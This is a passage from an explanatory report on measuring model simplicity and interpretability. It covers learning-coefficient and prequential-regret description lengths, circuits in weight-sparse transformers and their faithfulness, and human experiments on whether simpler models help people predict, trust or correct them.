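The number of bits a parameter needs depends on how precisely one has to set it. Suppose a model has a single parameter w between −1 and 1, its best value is 0, and any other value raises the loss by w². To keep the rise below 0.0001, w must lie within 0.01 of zero, which is 1% of its range. Specifying w that precisely takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, w can lie anywhere within 0.1 of zero, which is 10% of its range and takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to specify.

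If the tolerated rise in loss is ε, the acceptable share of the range is ε^(1/2) for w² and ε^(1/4) for w⁴. The exponent is the local learning coefficient, λ. It is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, and

bits needed = λ × log₂(1/ε)

| Rise in loss | λ | Bits at ε = 0.01 | Bits at ε = 0.0001 | Bits at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100w² | 1/2 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| w² | 1/2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
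| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| none, whatever w is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The steeper curve 100w² always costs 3.3 bits more than w², but both costs grow at the same rate as the tolerance shrinks. λ measures only this rate, so steepness doesn't affect it. (For 100w², the formula above therefore leaves out the constant 3.3 bits.)

With n examples, there is little point in setting the parameters so precisely that the loss is within much less than 1/n of its minimum. Putting ε = 1/n into the formula gives a cost of λ log n, so λ takes the place of half the parameter count:

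total length ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code of about this length exists if the examples are independent and some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly. If every parameter matters the way w does in w², λ equals d/2, which gives the classical formula. In neural networks, λ is usually less than d/2.

For example, suppose a unit multiplies its input by w₁, the next unit multiplies the result by w₂, and the correct output is always zero. The loss is then proportional to (w₁w₂)². If either weight is near zero, the other can be almost anything, so λ is 1/2 for the pair, compared with 1 if the loss were w₁² + w₂². At a tolerance of 0.0001, specifying the pair takes about 4 bits instead of about 14.

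The solution that the formula favours can change as the amount of data grows. Suppose one setting of a network's parameters has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 100. With 1,000 examples, the total lengths (using natural logarithms) are 569 and 1,181, so the formula favours the simpler solution. Beyond about 104,000 examples, it favours the more complex one. Urdshals and colleagues describe such reversals as phase transitions, and note that researchers have seen similar jumps during ordinary training, where the theory is less developed.

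### Testing λ on Pythia models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start from the trained parameters, move them around at random in a way that favours low loss, and record the average loss along the way:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss of the trained network)

Here nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. When the loss rises as w², the average rise in the samples is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. When it rises as w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4, and both estimates are correct.

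In practice, the sampling also pulls the parameters back toward their trained values to keep it local, and this pull can bias the estimate. With the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used for large models, the estimate for w² would fall from 1/2 to 1/12.

They tested the estimates on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, each saved at different points in training. To measure how compressible each saved copy was, they rounded every parameter to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5.

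Copies with a higher estimated λ needed more values, so they were harder to compress. Over long stretches of training the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98. However, the researchers chose which copies to include in each fit. Both quantities also rise during training, so they would correlate even if they were unrelated, and plotting the number of values against the training step gave similar curves.

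Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the models mostly became harder to compress as λ rose, but this trend levelled off late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) at random gave results too erratic to compare with λ.

The absolute values of λ are also hard to believe, because the estimates were only in the hundreds. By the researchers' formula, a model with a billion parameters and a λ of 500 should need about half a millionth of a bit per parameter at this tolerance. The formula is accurate only for small tolerances, and 0.5 isn't small, but the gap between this figure and the number of bits actually needed is enormous. Urdshals and colleagues call the estimates unrealistic and sensitive to the sampling settings,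 so they compare each model only with itself at other points in training. λ may therefore be useful for tracking whether a model becomes more complex as it trains, but not yet for judging which of two different models is simpler.

### Prequential regret

Another way to estimate description length is to send the labels without sending the parameters. The sender and receiver both know the inputs and the training procedure. The sender transmits the labels for a first block of examples, and both sides train the same network on it. They use that network's predictions to code the labels in the next block, retrain on both blocks, and continue. The receiver ends up with all the labels and a copy of the trained network.

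This is a prequential code ("prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential"). Its regret is the length of the whole transmission minus the length the encoded labels would have had if both sides had used the final network from the start. The table shows made-up code lengths, in bits, for 400 yes-or-no labels sent in four blocks of 100.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total | Cost with the final network | Regret |
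|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule the network learns quickly | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 120 | 4 | 116 |
| A rule it learns slowly | 100 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 210 | 4 | 206 |
| Random labels it memorizes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Regret is high when a network needs many examples before it predicts well. In October 2026, Yang, Shi and colleagues proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that regret, averaged over possible datasets, is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters. An earlier argument had treated regret as including the bits needed to describe the model, but did not establish which description length regret bounds.

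The proof assumes that the trained network gives the true training labels at least as high a probability as someone could by inferring them from the final parameters and the inputs. Nobody can check this assumption directly for a real network. According to Yang and colleagues, it tends to hold when the network fits its training data well, and to fail when the network underfits or when its parameters nearly identify the labels, as they may after heavy memorization.

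The regret was tested on 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The classifiers differed in depth and training settings. On CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. An existing estimate of how much information the parameters hold about the training data had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap measured in loss and 0.08 with the gap measured in classification errors. On CIFAR-100, three networks that badly underfitted their data had negative regrets, which can't bound any description length.

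The high correlation is partly expected, because regret is calculated from losses on new data. Each new block consists of examples the network hasn't yet trained on, so the prequential code is the sum of the network's losses on new data, and regret is that sum minus its loss on training data. The experiments show that regret predicts generalization well, but they are only indirect evidence that it measures the network's complexity. Yang and colleagues have not tested it on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Computing regret also requires repeating the training in stages (40 in their experiments), so someone who has only the finished model can't compute it.

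### Short but unreadable

A short description can be hard to understand. A program that encrypts messages may fit on a page or two, but nobody can tell from reading the program what a given message will turn into. The 200-term price formula from the start of this report takes far more bits to write down, yet a person can read prices off its curve.

λ and regret also measure length in a language that people don't use. For λ, a prediction function is simple if many nearby settings of the network's parameters compute it almost equally well, so the score depends on the network's design. For regret, the description length is relative to the networks that the same training procedure would produce from other labels. A procedure that ignored the labels and always returned the same elaborate network would have a description length of zero by this definition.

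Both measures also give one number for the whole network, so they don't show which parts to read.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

A circuit is a small set of connected parts inside a network that together perform one task. Counting these parts comes closer to the measure of simplicity a reader needs, because a person could in principle trace them one by one.

In ordinary "dense" networks, where almost every weight is nonzero, circuits tend to be large and tangled. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network stores more learned features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units. Features then share connections. Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, describes "interference weights", which link features that never interact on real data. These weights are hard to tell apart from useful ones.

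In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this by changing how they trained the network. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in their sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 86% has a loss of 0.15. They froze every part outside the circuit at its average value.

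For a given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted Python code equally well overall. Removing only the circuit for a task badly damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes (units or channels that carry a value) and 9 edges (the nonzero weights between them). It works in two steps:

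1. An early layer computes two values at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

A circuit for counting brackets let the researchers test their understanding more strongly, by predicting a mistake the model would make. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. They found that the circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense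 models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues closely studied only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability" and doesn't fully capture what people mean by the term.

### A performance curve over internal parts

Plotting loss against circuit size shows how performance changes with the fraction of the network's internal parts used, instead of the fraction of input features. The smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 corresponds to the smallest fraction of features that reaches a performance target.

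The horizontal axis shows the number of edges rather than the fraction used, which avoids the problem of unused columns. The same nine-edge circuit would use a smaller fraction of the edges in a wider network, but it would be just as hard to read.

The measured circuit size depends on the search method as much as input curves depend on the ranking of features. Gao and colleagues trained an on-off switch for every node, with a penalty on the number left on, and found much smaller circuits than they did by ranking the nodes once by importance. A search better suited to dense models could therefore change the 16-fold gap.

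By August 2026, researchers were scoring such curves on much larger models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix of an already trained dense model as the product of two sparse matrices. Each coordinate between the two matrices becomes a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The researchers rank the units by importance for a task and draw two curves on held-out examples, one for sufficiency (keeping only the top units) and one for necessity (ablating them).

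A circuit's size can be measured by counting its units or its edges, and the two counts can give very different impressions. In a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a unit connected to everything has 2,000 edges, while one that reads from ten inputs and writes to ten outputs has 20. A circuit of five densely connected units would therefore look small if we counted units and very large if we counted edges.

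Yan and colleagues compared their method with others on tasks such as choosing the right pronoun. For a fair comparison, they required the versions of the model to have almost the same loss before any pruning. Their method usually needed fewer edges to reach the same sufficiency and necessity, in models with up to 27 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-27B). But in the larger models they replaced only one matrix at a time, so the curves describe the circuit within that matrix. They replaced all 48 weight matrices, including those in attention, only in GPT-2 Small, which is much older and smaller.

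The size of a circuit also depends on what counts as a part. Many researchers have used learned features from sparse autoencoders, assuming that individual units give a poor description. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the units between the attention layers of ordinary language models gave circuits just as sparse.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

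A search for the smallest circuit can find one that performs the task differently from the original network. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense models, although on one of three tasks only some of the sparse models did.

The replication then used the same kind of search on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Rita was at the store", the circuit had to predict "when" if the name was a woman's and "is" if it was a man's. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but a circuit of about 30 nodes got it right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. So a small circuit with a low loss can be partly a product of the search.

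Another test used sentences with two names, where the model had to pick the pronoun that matched the first. The search for circuits used only sentences that paired a man's name with a woman's. On these, a circuit can succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it wasn't relying on this shortcut. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences.

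These searches set the ablated nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The replication found that using averages usually gave larger circuits, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task, and suggests that these circuits may have been more faithful. It mainly advises against judging methods only by loss and circuit size, since the easiest way to improve both may be to find misleading circuits. A commenter on the post suggested ablating random or deliberately difficult subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the circuit couldn't depend on errors that happen to cancel out.

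Tools that replace parts of a network with something easier to read can have the same problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model whose true computation takes several steps. The transcoder rewrote it as a sum of one-step circuits that matched its behaviour but hid how it worked.

### Capability, cost and scale

Making a network sparser tends to make its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found that widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed could improve both. The network can then spread its computation over more units, each with fewer connections.

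A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. One reason is that graphics chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units are about 16 times faster than the rest. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a special model is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

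Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists the size limit and the amount of computing required as unsolved problems.

One way around the limit is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. In a first test, the researchers changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single closing mark after a double opening one. Methods that work on finished models, such as that of Yan and colleagues, don't require sparse training.

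Since 2025, researchers have also made progress by studying the sparse models more closely. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights have a describable purpose. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters.

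To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed only if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of the text, since a rule that covers nearly everything would otherwise pass easily. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On one new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
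|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because they have the same design. The sparse one has about six times as many reliably describable weights. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test. Some of these have almost no effect on the output, so there may be little to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed.

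### How much computation a learned feature needs

One can also measure the complexity of a single learned feature by how many layers the network needs to compute it. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), Fel, Béthune and colleagues did this for 10,000 features they extracted from the layer just before the output of one ResNet50 trained on ImageNet.

For each layer, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the strength of the learned feature from the activity in that layer. They scored how much information the formula recovered, and defined

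complexity = 1 − average score over the layers

Suppose a network has ten layers, and the score is 1 where the formula predicts perfectly and 0 where it fails. A learned feature that is readable from the first layer onward has a complexity of 0. One that becomes readable only at the ninth layer scores 1 in two layers out of ten, so its complexity is 0.8. (One sentence in the paper gives the scale the other way round, but the formula and the results agree that higher means more complex.)

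The simplest learned features responded to lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks and colours such as those of grass and sky. The most complex responded to details such as whiskers, insect legs and ears. More complex features tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5.

The features that contributed most to the network's decisions were mostly simple by the end of training, but not after the first pass through the training images. The most important 1% of features also became simpler during training, meaning that earlier layers could supply them. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with the most heavily used features settling near the input.

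The score relies on the assumption that a linear formula can read the information in each layer. If a layer holds the information in another form, the learned feature will seem more complex than it is. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption clearly fails early in training, so part of the apparent simplification may come from layers becoming easier to read. The score also depends on the network's depth. Adding ten layers that only pass information along would make the learned feature with a complexity of 0.8 readable in 12 layers out of 20, lowering its complexity to 0.4.

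A learned feature with a low complexity score isn't necessarily easier for people to understand. A whisker detector is among the most complex features by this measure, but anyone can recognise whiskers and see why they help to identify a cat. A watermark detector is among the simplest, and a network that relies on it has probably learned a shortcut.

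## Does a simpler model help people understand it?

A simpler model can make its output easier for people to predict, at least when they can see how the model works. There is much less evidence that simplicity helps people decide when to rely on a model and when to overrule it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran the largest experiments on this question, with 3,800 participants in four rounds. They preregistered each round, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before running it and couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

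### Predicting the model's output

The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About a fifth of them estimated apartment prices without a model. The others were given either the two-feature apartment model or a version with all eight features, with its coefficients either shown or hidden.

Everyone could see all eight features of every apartment. The two models had the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, and their predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for almost all the apartments. Differences between the groups therefore had to come from how the model looked.

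After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

People who could see the two-feature model made the smallest errors in guessing its predictions, and people who could see the eight-feature model made the largest. Their errors were even larger than those of people who couldn't see inside the model. The researchers hadn't planned this second comparison, but a repeat of the experiment gave the same result. One possible reason is that people who could see the eight-feature model tried to do eight multiplications in their heads, while people who couldn't see inside the model guessed from the examples they had seen.

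A pilot study for the third experiment suggests that people can also learn a small model. Participants who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments estimated the prices of new ones before the model made any prediction, and their estimates were unusually close to the model's. They had probably started using $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot themselves.

Slack and colleagues tested their operation count, the number of steps a model takes to compute one prediction, on a wider range of models. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed answers from the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, which all gave yes-or-no answers on artificial data with two to five features. The first task was to work out the model's output for a given input, and the second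 was to work out the output after a small change to that input. The table shows the share of people who answered correctly.

| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the given input | 77% | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| Output after a small change | 77% | 62% | 54% | 50% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% | 25% |

These percentages overstate how many people worked out the answers, because a random guess is right half the time. If everyone who couldn't work out the first answer guessed at random, about 54% of people worked it out for the tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the network. On the second task, the results for the network were indistinguishable from guessing.

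People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. The link with accuracy was weaker. People clearly made more mistakes on trees with more operations, but the logistic regressions and networks showed no clear trend. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that have more than about 100 operations. However, only the networks were that large, so the poor results could be due to the type of model.

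The way the models were shown on screen may also have favored the trees. Participants saw a tree as a diagram and only had to follow a path. For the other two models, they had to fill in a form with multiplications and sums, then put the total into a formula with an exponent.

### Lines, concepts and repeated terms

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of complexity make a rule set harder to use. Their rules described which foods imaginary aliens like, or which medicines would help them, so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Participants chose a suitable food or medicine, checked someone else's recommendation, or said whether changing one observation would change the answer.

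Among other things, they varied the number of concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Psychology gives a reason to expect that naming such combinations helps. George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, but that one item can be a familiar chunk. For example, someone who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA can remember the letters CIAFBINSA as three items instead of nine.

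The table shows how each change to the rules affected the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medicine version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
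| One more repetition of each condition | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

Going from one concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. (After correction for the number of tests, length mattered in only one version. The paper's text says it was the food version, but the figures in its table point to the medicine version.)

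Naming the concepts made people slower, contrary to what Lage and colleagues expected. In the earlier example, defining "large" apartments on a separate line reduced the total number of conditions, but these results suggest that the shorter version could take longer to use. The researchers guess that separate definitions make the rules harder to scan. A person who used the same rules every day might learn the names and get faster, but the participants answered only 12 or 18 questions.

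In this experiment, people had to use all the concepts to answer any question about them, but could skip lines that didn't apply. Part of the difference may therefore come from the number of steps needed to work out one answer. An operation count is closer to measuring that than the length of the rule set is.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking more time. With a time limit, the same rules might have caused more mistakes.

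*Rules or Weights?* (February 2026) compared explanations given as rules with explanations given as weights on features, and found no significant effect of complexity. Participants predicted an AI system's outputs with and without the explanation in front of them. People who had learned from rules did much better when they could still see the rules, while weights seemed easier to remember. This fits the pilot result on apartments, where people carried two coefficients over to new cases.

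Which form worked better also depended on the data. Weights worked better than rules for predicting wine quality once the explanation was gone, but worse for classifying mushrooms with the explanation in view. One reason given in the study is that the mushroom tree was two leaves smaller, but this is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that complexity had no effect.

### Following a model that is right

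On the ten ordinary apartments, the model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' own estimates. They would have done better by copying the model, so a presentation that made them follow it more closely would have helped.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected the visible two-feature model to have this effect. They measured how far each person's final price estimate was from the model's prediction, and found no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the closed box with eight features. They had chosen the number of participants to give an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller one. But they also found no difference in the second and third experiments.

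People said they were more confident in the visible two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates didn't reflect that confidence. In the second experiment, the difference in stated confidence was not significant. Asking people only how much they trusted each model might therefore have given the wrong idea of what they would do.

Distance from the model's prediction is an imperfect measure of its influence, because someone may have had nearly the same number in mind already. The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, therefore asked for a price estimate before and after people saw the prediction:

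weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first says $600,000, the model predicts $1,000,000, and the person settles on $800,000, the weight is 0.5. If they adopt the model's prediction, the weight is 1. This measure also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the closed box with eight features. Describing the closed box as a human expert made no difference either.

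Only the visible version with eight features seemed to change how closely people followed the model. In the first two experiments, people who saw it strayed further from the model's predictions than the other groups and made larger errors, though this comparison was again unplanned. Some of them may have distrusted the formula because it gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms. That weight makes sense as a correction for counting bedrooms and bathrooms separately, but it looks wrong on its own.

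Neither of these measures distinguishes sensible reliance from blind reliance. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, propose a score that does. They start from mutual information, which measures in bits how much one set of answers reveals about another. Dividing it by the average response time gives a rate in bits per second, which rewards people for being both fast and accurate. Their trust score is

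trust = rate for people's answers and the model's / rate for people's answers and the truth

A score above 1 means that people's answers track the model more closely than they track the truth. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and each is right half the time. If people agree with the model on 90% of cases and with the truth on 80%, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and 0.28 bits, and the score is 1.9. (Schmidt and Biessmann describe the score as including the time people take, but in their formula the time cancels out if both rates come from the same answers.)

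One study tested explanations of models that sorted books into categories and judged whether film reviews were positive. The explanations more than doubled people's productivity at labelling the texts. But the study didn't vary the size of the model, so it can't show whether people would judge better when to rely on a simpler one.

### Catching a model's mistakes

The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the model priced both too high. One was the made-up apartment with three bathrooms, which it priced at about $1.5 million.

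People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, so the researchers could compare people's estimates with its sale price. People who had a model gave less accurate estimates than people who had none, and those who could see the coefficients were less accurate than those who couldn't.

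The researchers wondered whether people simply didn't know what apartments cost in New York. They repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American prices. The $1.5 million prediction became $150,000, and people who could see the model's coefficients again corrected it less than those who couldn't.

Seeing the coefficients made people worse at catching the model's errors, even when it had only two features. The number of features predicted how well people could simulate a model whose coefficients they could see, but it didn't seem to matter much for catching errors.

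In the third experiment, participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. This time, those who later saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the two errors than those who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for these results. The first is information overload, meaning that the extra numbers on the screen keep people from noticing that an apartment is odd. People who had already looked at each apartment on its own would have been more likely to notice.

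The second is anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they can see. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their own guess at the model's prediction when they estimated the price. Those who saw the model's coefficients could guess correctly that it would predict a very high price, which left them with a high number in view. Those who saw only a closed box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout. They guessed too low, which happened to pull their price estimates in the right direction.

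The fourth experiment was designed to separate the two explanations. It had 800 participants, used only the two-feature model, and left out the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. It included the $1.5 million apartment and an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,140,000. People who could see the coefficients again corrected the model's error less on both apartments. They hadn't guessed the model's prediction first, so anchoring on that guess can't explain the result.

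Half of the participants also saw a red message telling them to take into account the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the errors more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. The result was clearer for the $1.5 million apartment than for the smaller one.

This fits the idea that people had overlooked the strange layout, though "overload" is a strong word for a formula with three numbers. The results also fit another explanation. People who can check that the sum is right may feel that the price is justified, and a warning about the layout might work by undermining that feeling rather than by drawing attention to something they had overlooked. An experiment that showed people the same quantity of irrelevant numbers could help distinguish these explanations.

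The result has some support outside the apartment task. According to Lage and colleagues, Bussone and others found in 2015 that overly detailed explanations from a clinical decision system increased trust but made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust.

Visible coefficients were still useful for finding the flaw. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the strange apartments after seeing from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. A person who audits a formula before anyone uses it can look for inputs that would break it. The participants only priced one apartment after another, so they had to notice the odd cases as they came up.

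The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's details until users ask to see them. The experiments tested versions of the first two suggestions.

### When people prefer larger models

Lage and colleagues cite two studies, by Allahyari and Lavesson and by Elomaa, that found larger models can be easier to understand. Slack and colleagues point out that Allahyari and Lavesson measured how understandable people thought the models were, not how well they could use them. The apartment experiments show that these can differ, since people reported more confidence in a model that they didn't follow any more closely.

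One reason to expect such results is that a short explanation may leave out something people need. Lage and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Kulesza and others that varied how complete a recommendation system's explanations were and whether everything in them was true. Completeness was important for helping people form an accurate picture of how the system worked.

A small model may also look too crude to trust. Participants who used the two-feature apartment model could see six other features that it ignored, including the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think some participants may have found the model overly simplistic. They think it might have helped to tell participants that adding the other six features would not make the model more accurate.

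People also may not prefer the model with the fewest parts. Lage and colleagues cite a 2004 study that found people preferred decision trees that test one feature at each split to trees that test weighted sums. Trees that test weighted sums often have far fewer leaves, as in the star and galaxy example.

*How Simple Can It Get?* (August 2026) found that the form of model people prefer depends on their profession. The study showed people four versions of a model for deciding on loans and of another for detecting fraud. One version was a formula made of a single product of features. The other three were simplified rules, some of which added up points and one of which was "directional". The table shows how often people in each profession preferred each form.

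| Form | People in finance and risk | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Rules with points | 29% | 72% |
| Formula | 14% | 10% |

For both loans and fraud, participants rated all three simplified rules as easier to understand than the formula. But when they were asked how a given condition would affect the prediction, between 92% and 100% of their answers were correct for every version. Simplification made the model feel easier but made little difference to basic understanding, which was already nearly perfect. A harder question might have revealed a difference.

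### Features that people understand

Counting a model's features treats "age" and "serum creatinine" as equally easy to understand. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) made a questionnaire to measure how easy a feature is to understand. People rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with eight statements about a numerical feature, or nine about a categorical one.

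The researchers started with a longer list of statements and revised it with help from experts, focus groups and a pilot study. Then 1,440 people each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, such as total cholesterol, debt and a personality score. The researchers used half the responses to choose the final statements and the other half to check that they still formed the same two groups.

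The statements in the first group, such as "I know what this feature measures", are about the feature itself. Those in the second are about whether the feature belongs in the model, including whether its influence on the outcome is fair. Someone may know exactly what a credit score is and still think a bank shouldn't use it. If this person gives a 5 to all five statements in the first group and a 1 to all three in the second, the average is 3.5, no higher than for a feature they only half understand. It therefore seems better to report the two groups separately.

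The scale also measures how well people think they understand a feature. Participants did not have to explain what total cholesterol is or say whether a value of 240 is high.

Such scores make it possible to choose features that people understand, as the clinicians' guidelines for the clock-drawing test recommended. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried this with models that predict which customers will leave a phone company and which patients smoke. They found the eight or nine most informative features for each task and kept the five that people had rated most understandable. For comparison, they trained other models on the five most informative features.

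In the smoking model, this replaced serum creatinine and Gtp (a liver enzyme) with age and weight. Both versions used height, gender and haemoglobin. The average understandability rating rose from 3.54 to 3.79 for the smoking model and from 3.96 to 4.16 for the customer model, while accuracy hardly changed.

The researchers turned the models' predictions into short written explanations and tested them in two ways in September 2026. In one test, 59 people rated the explanations on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with more understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the customer model and 0.08 points higher for the smoking model, but neither difference was significant.

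In the other test, 60 people saw both explanations of the same prediction and picked the one they understood better. They chose the one with more understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the customer model and 200 of 300 for the smoking model. After accounting for differences between people, the researchers estimate that people would make this choice about 64% and 72% of the time, respectively, both clearly above chance.

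The two tests don't necessarily conflict. People differ a lot in how generously they rate things, and these differences accounted for 55% of the remaining variation in ratings for the customer model and 80% for the smoking model. A direct comparison avoids most of that noise. But choosing the better of two explanations doesn't show that the difference is large. Rossberg and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured people's impressions, not their comprehension.

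These results make it plausible that ten features people understand would help them more than three they don't. The experiments don't test this, because every explanation had five features. In the apartment experiments, all eight features were familiar, but people still found the visible eight-feature model the hardest to simulate, which is a reason for caution. A fair test would vary both the number of features and how well people understand them.

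### Which measures people have tested

The table compares the measures by task. "Not tested" refers to the experiments described here.

| Measure | Predicting the output | Following a correct model | Catching an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Easier with two than with eight if the coefficients are visible | No difference in the planned tests | No strong effect |
| Length and concepts of a rule set | Slower, especially with more concepts | Not tested | Not tested |
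| Operation count | Slower, and less accurate for trees | Not tested | Not tested |
| Understandability of the features | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

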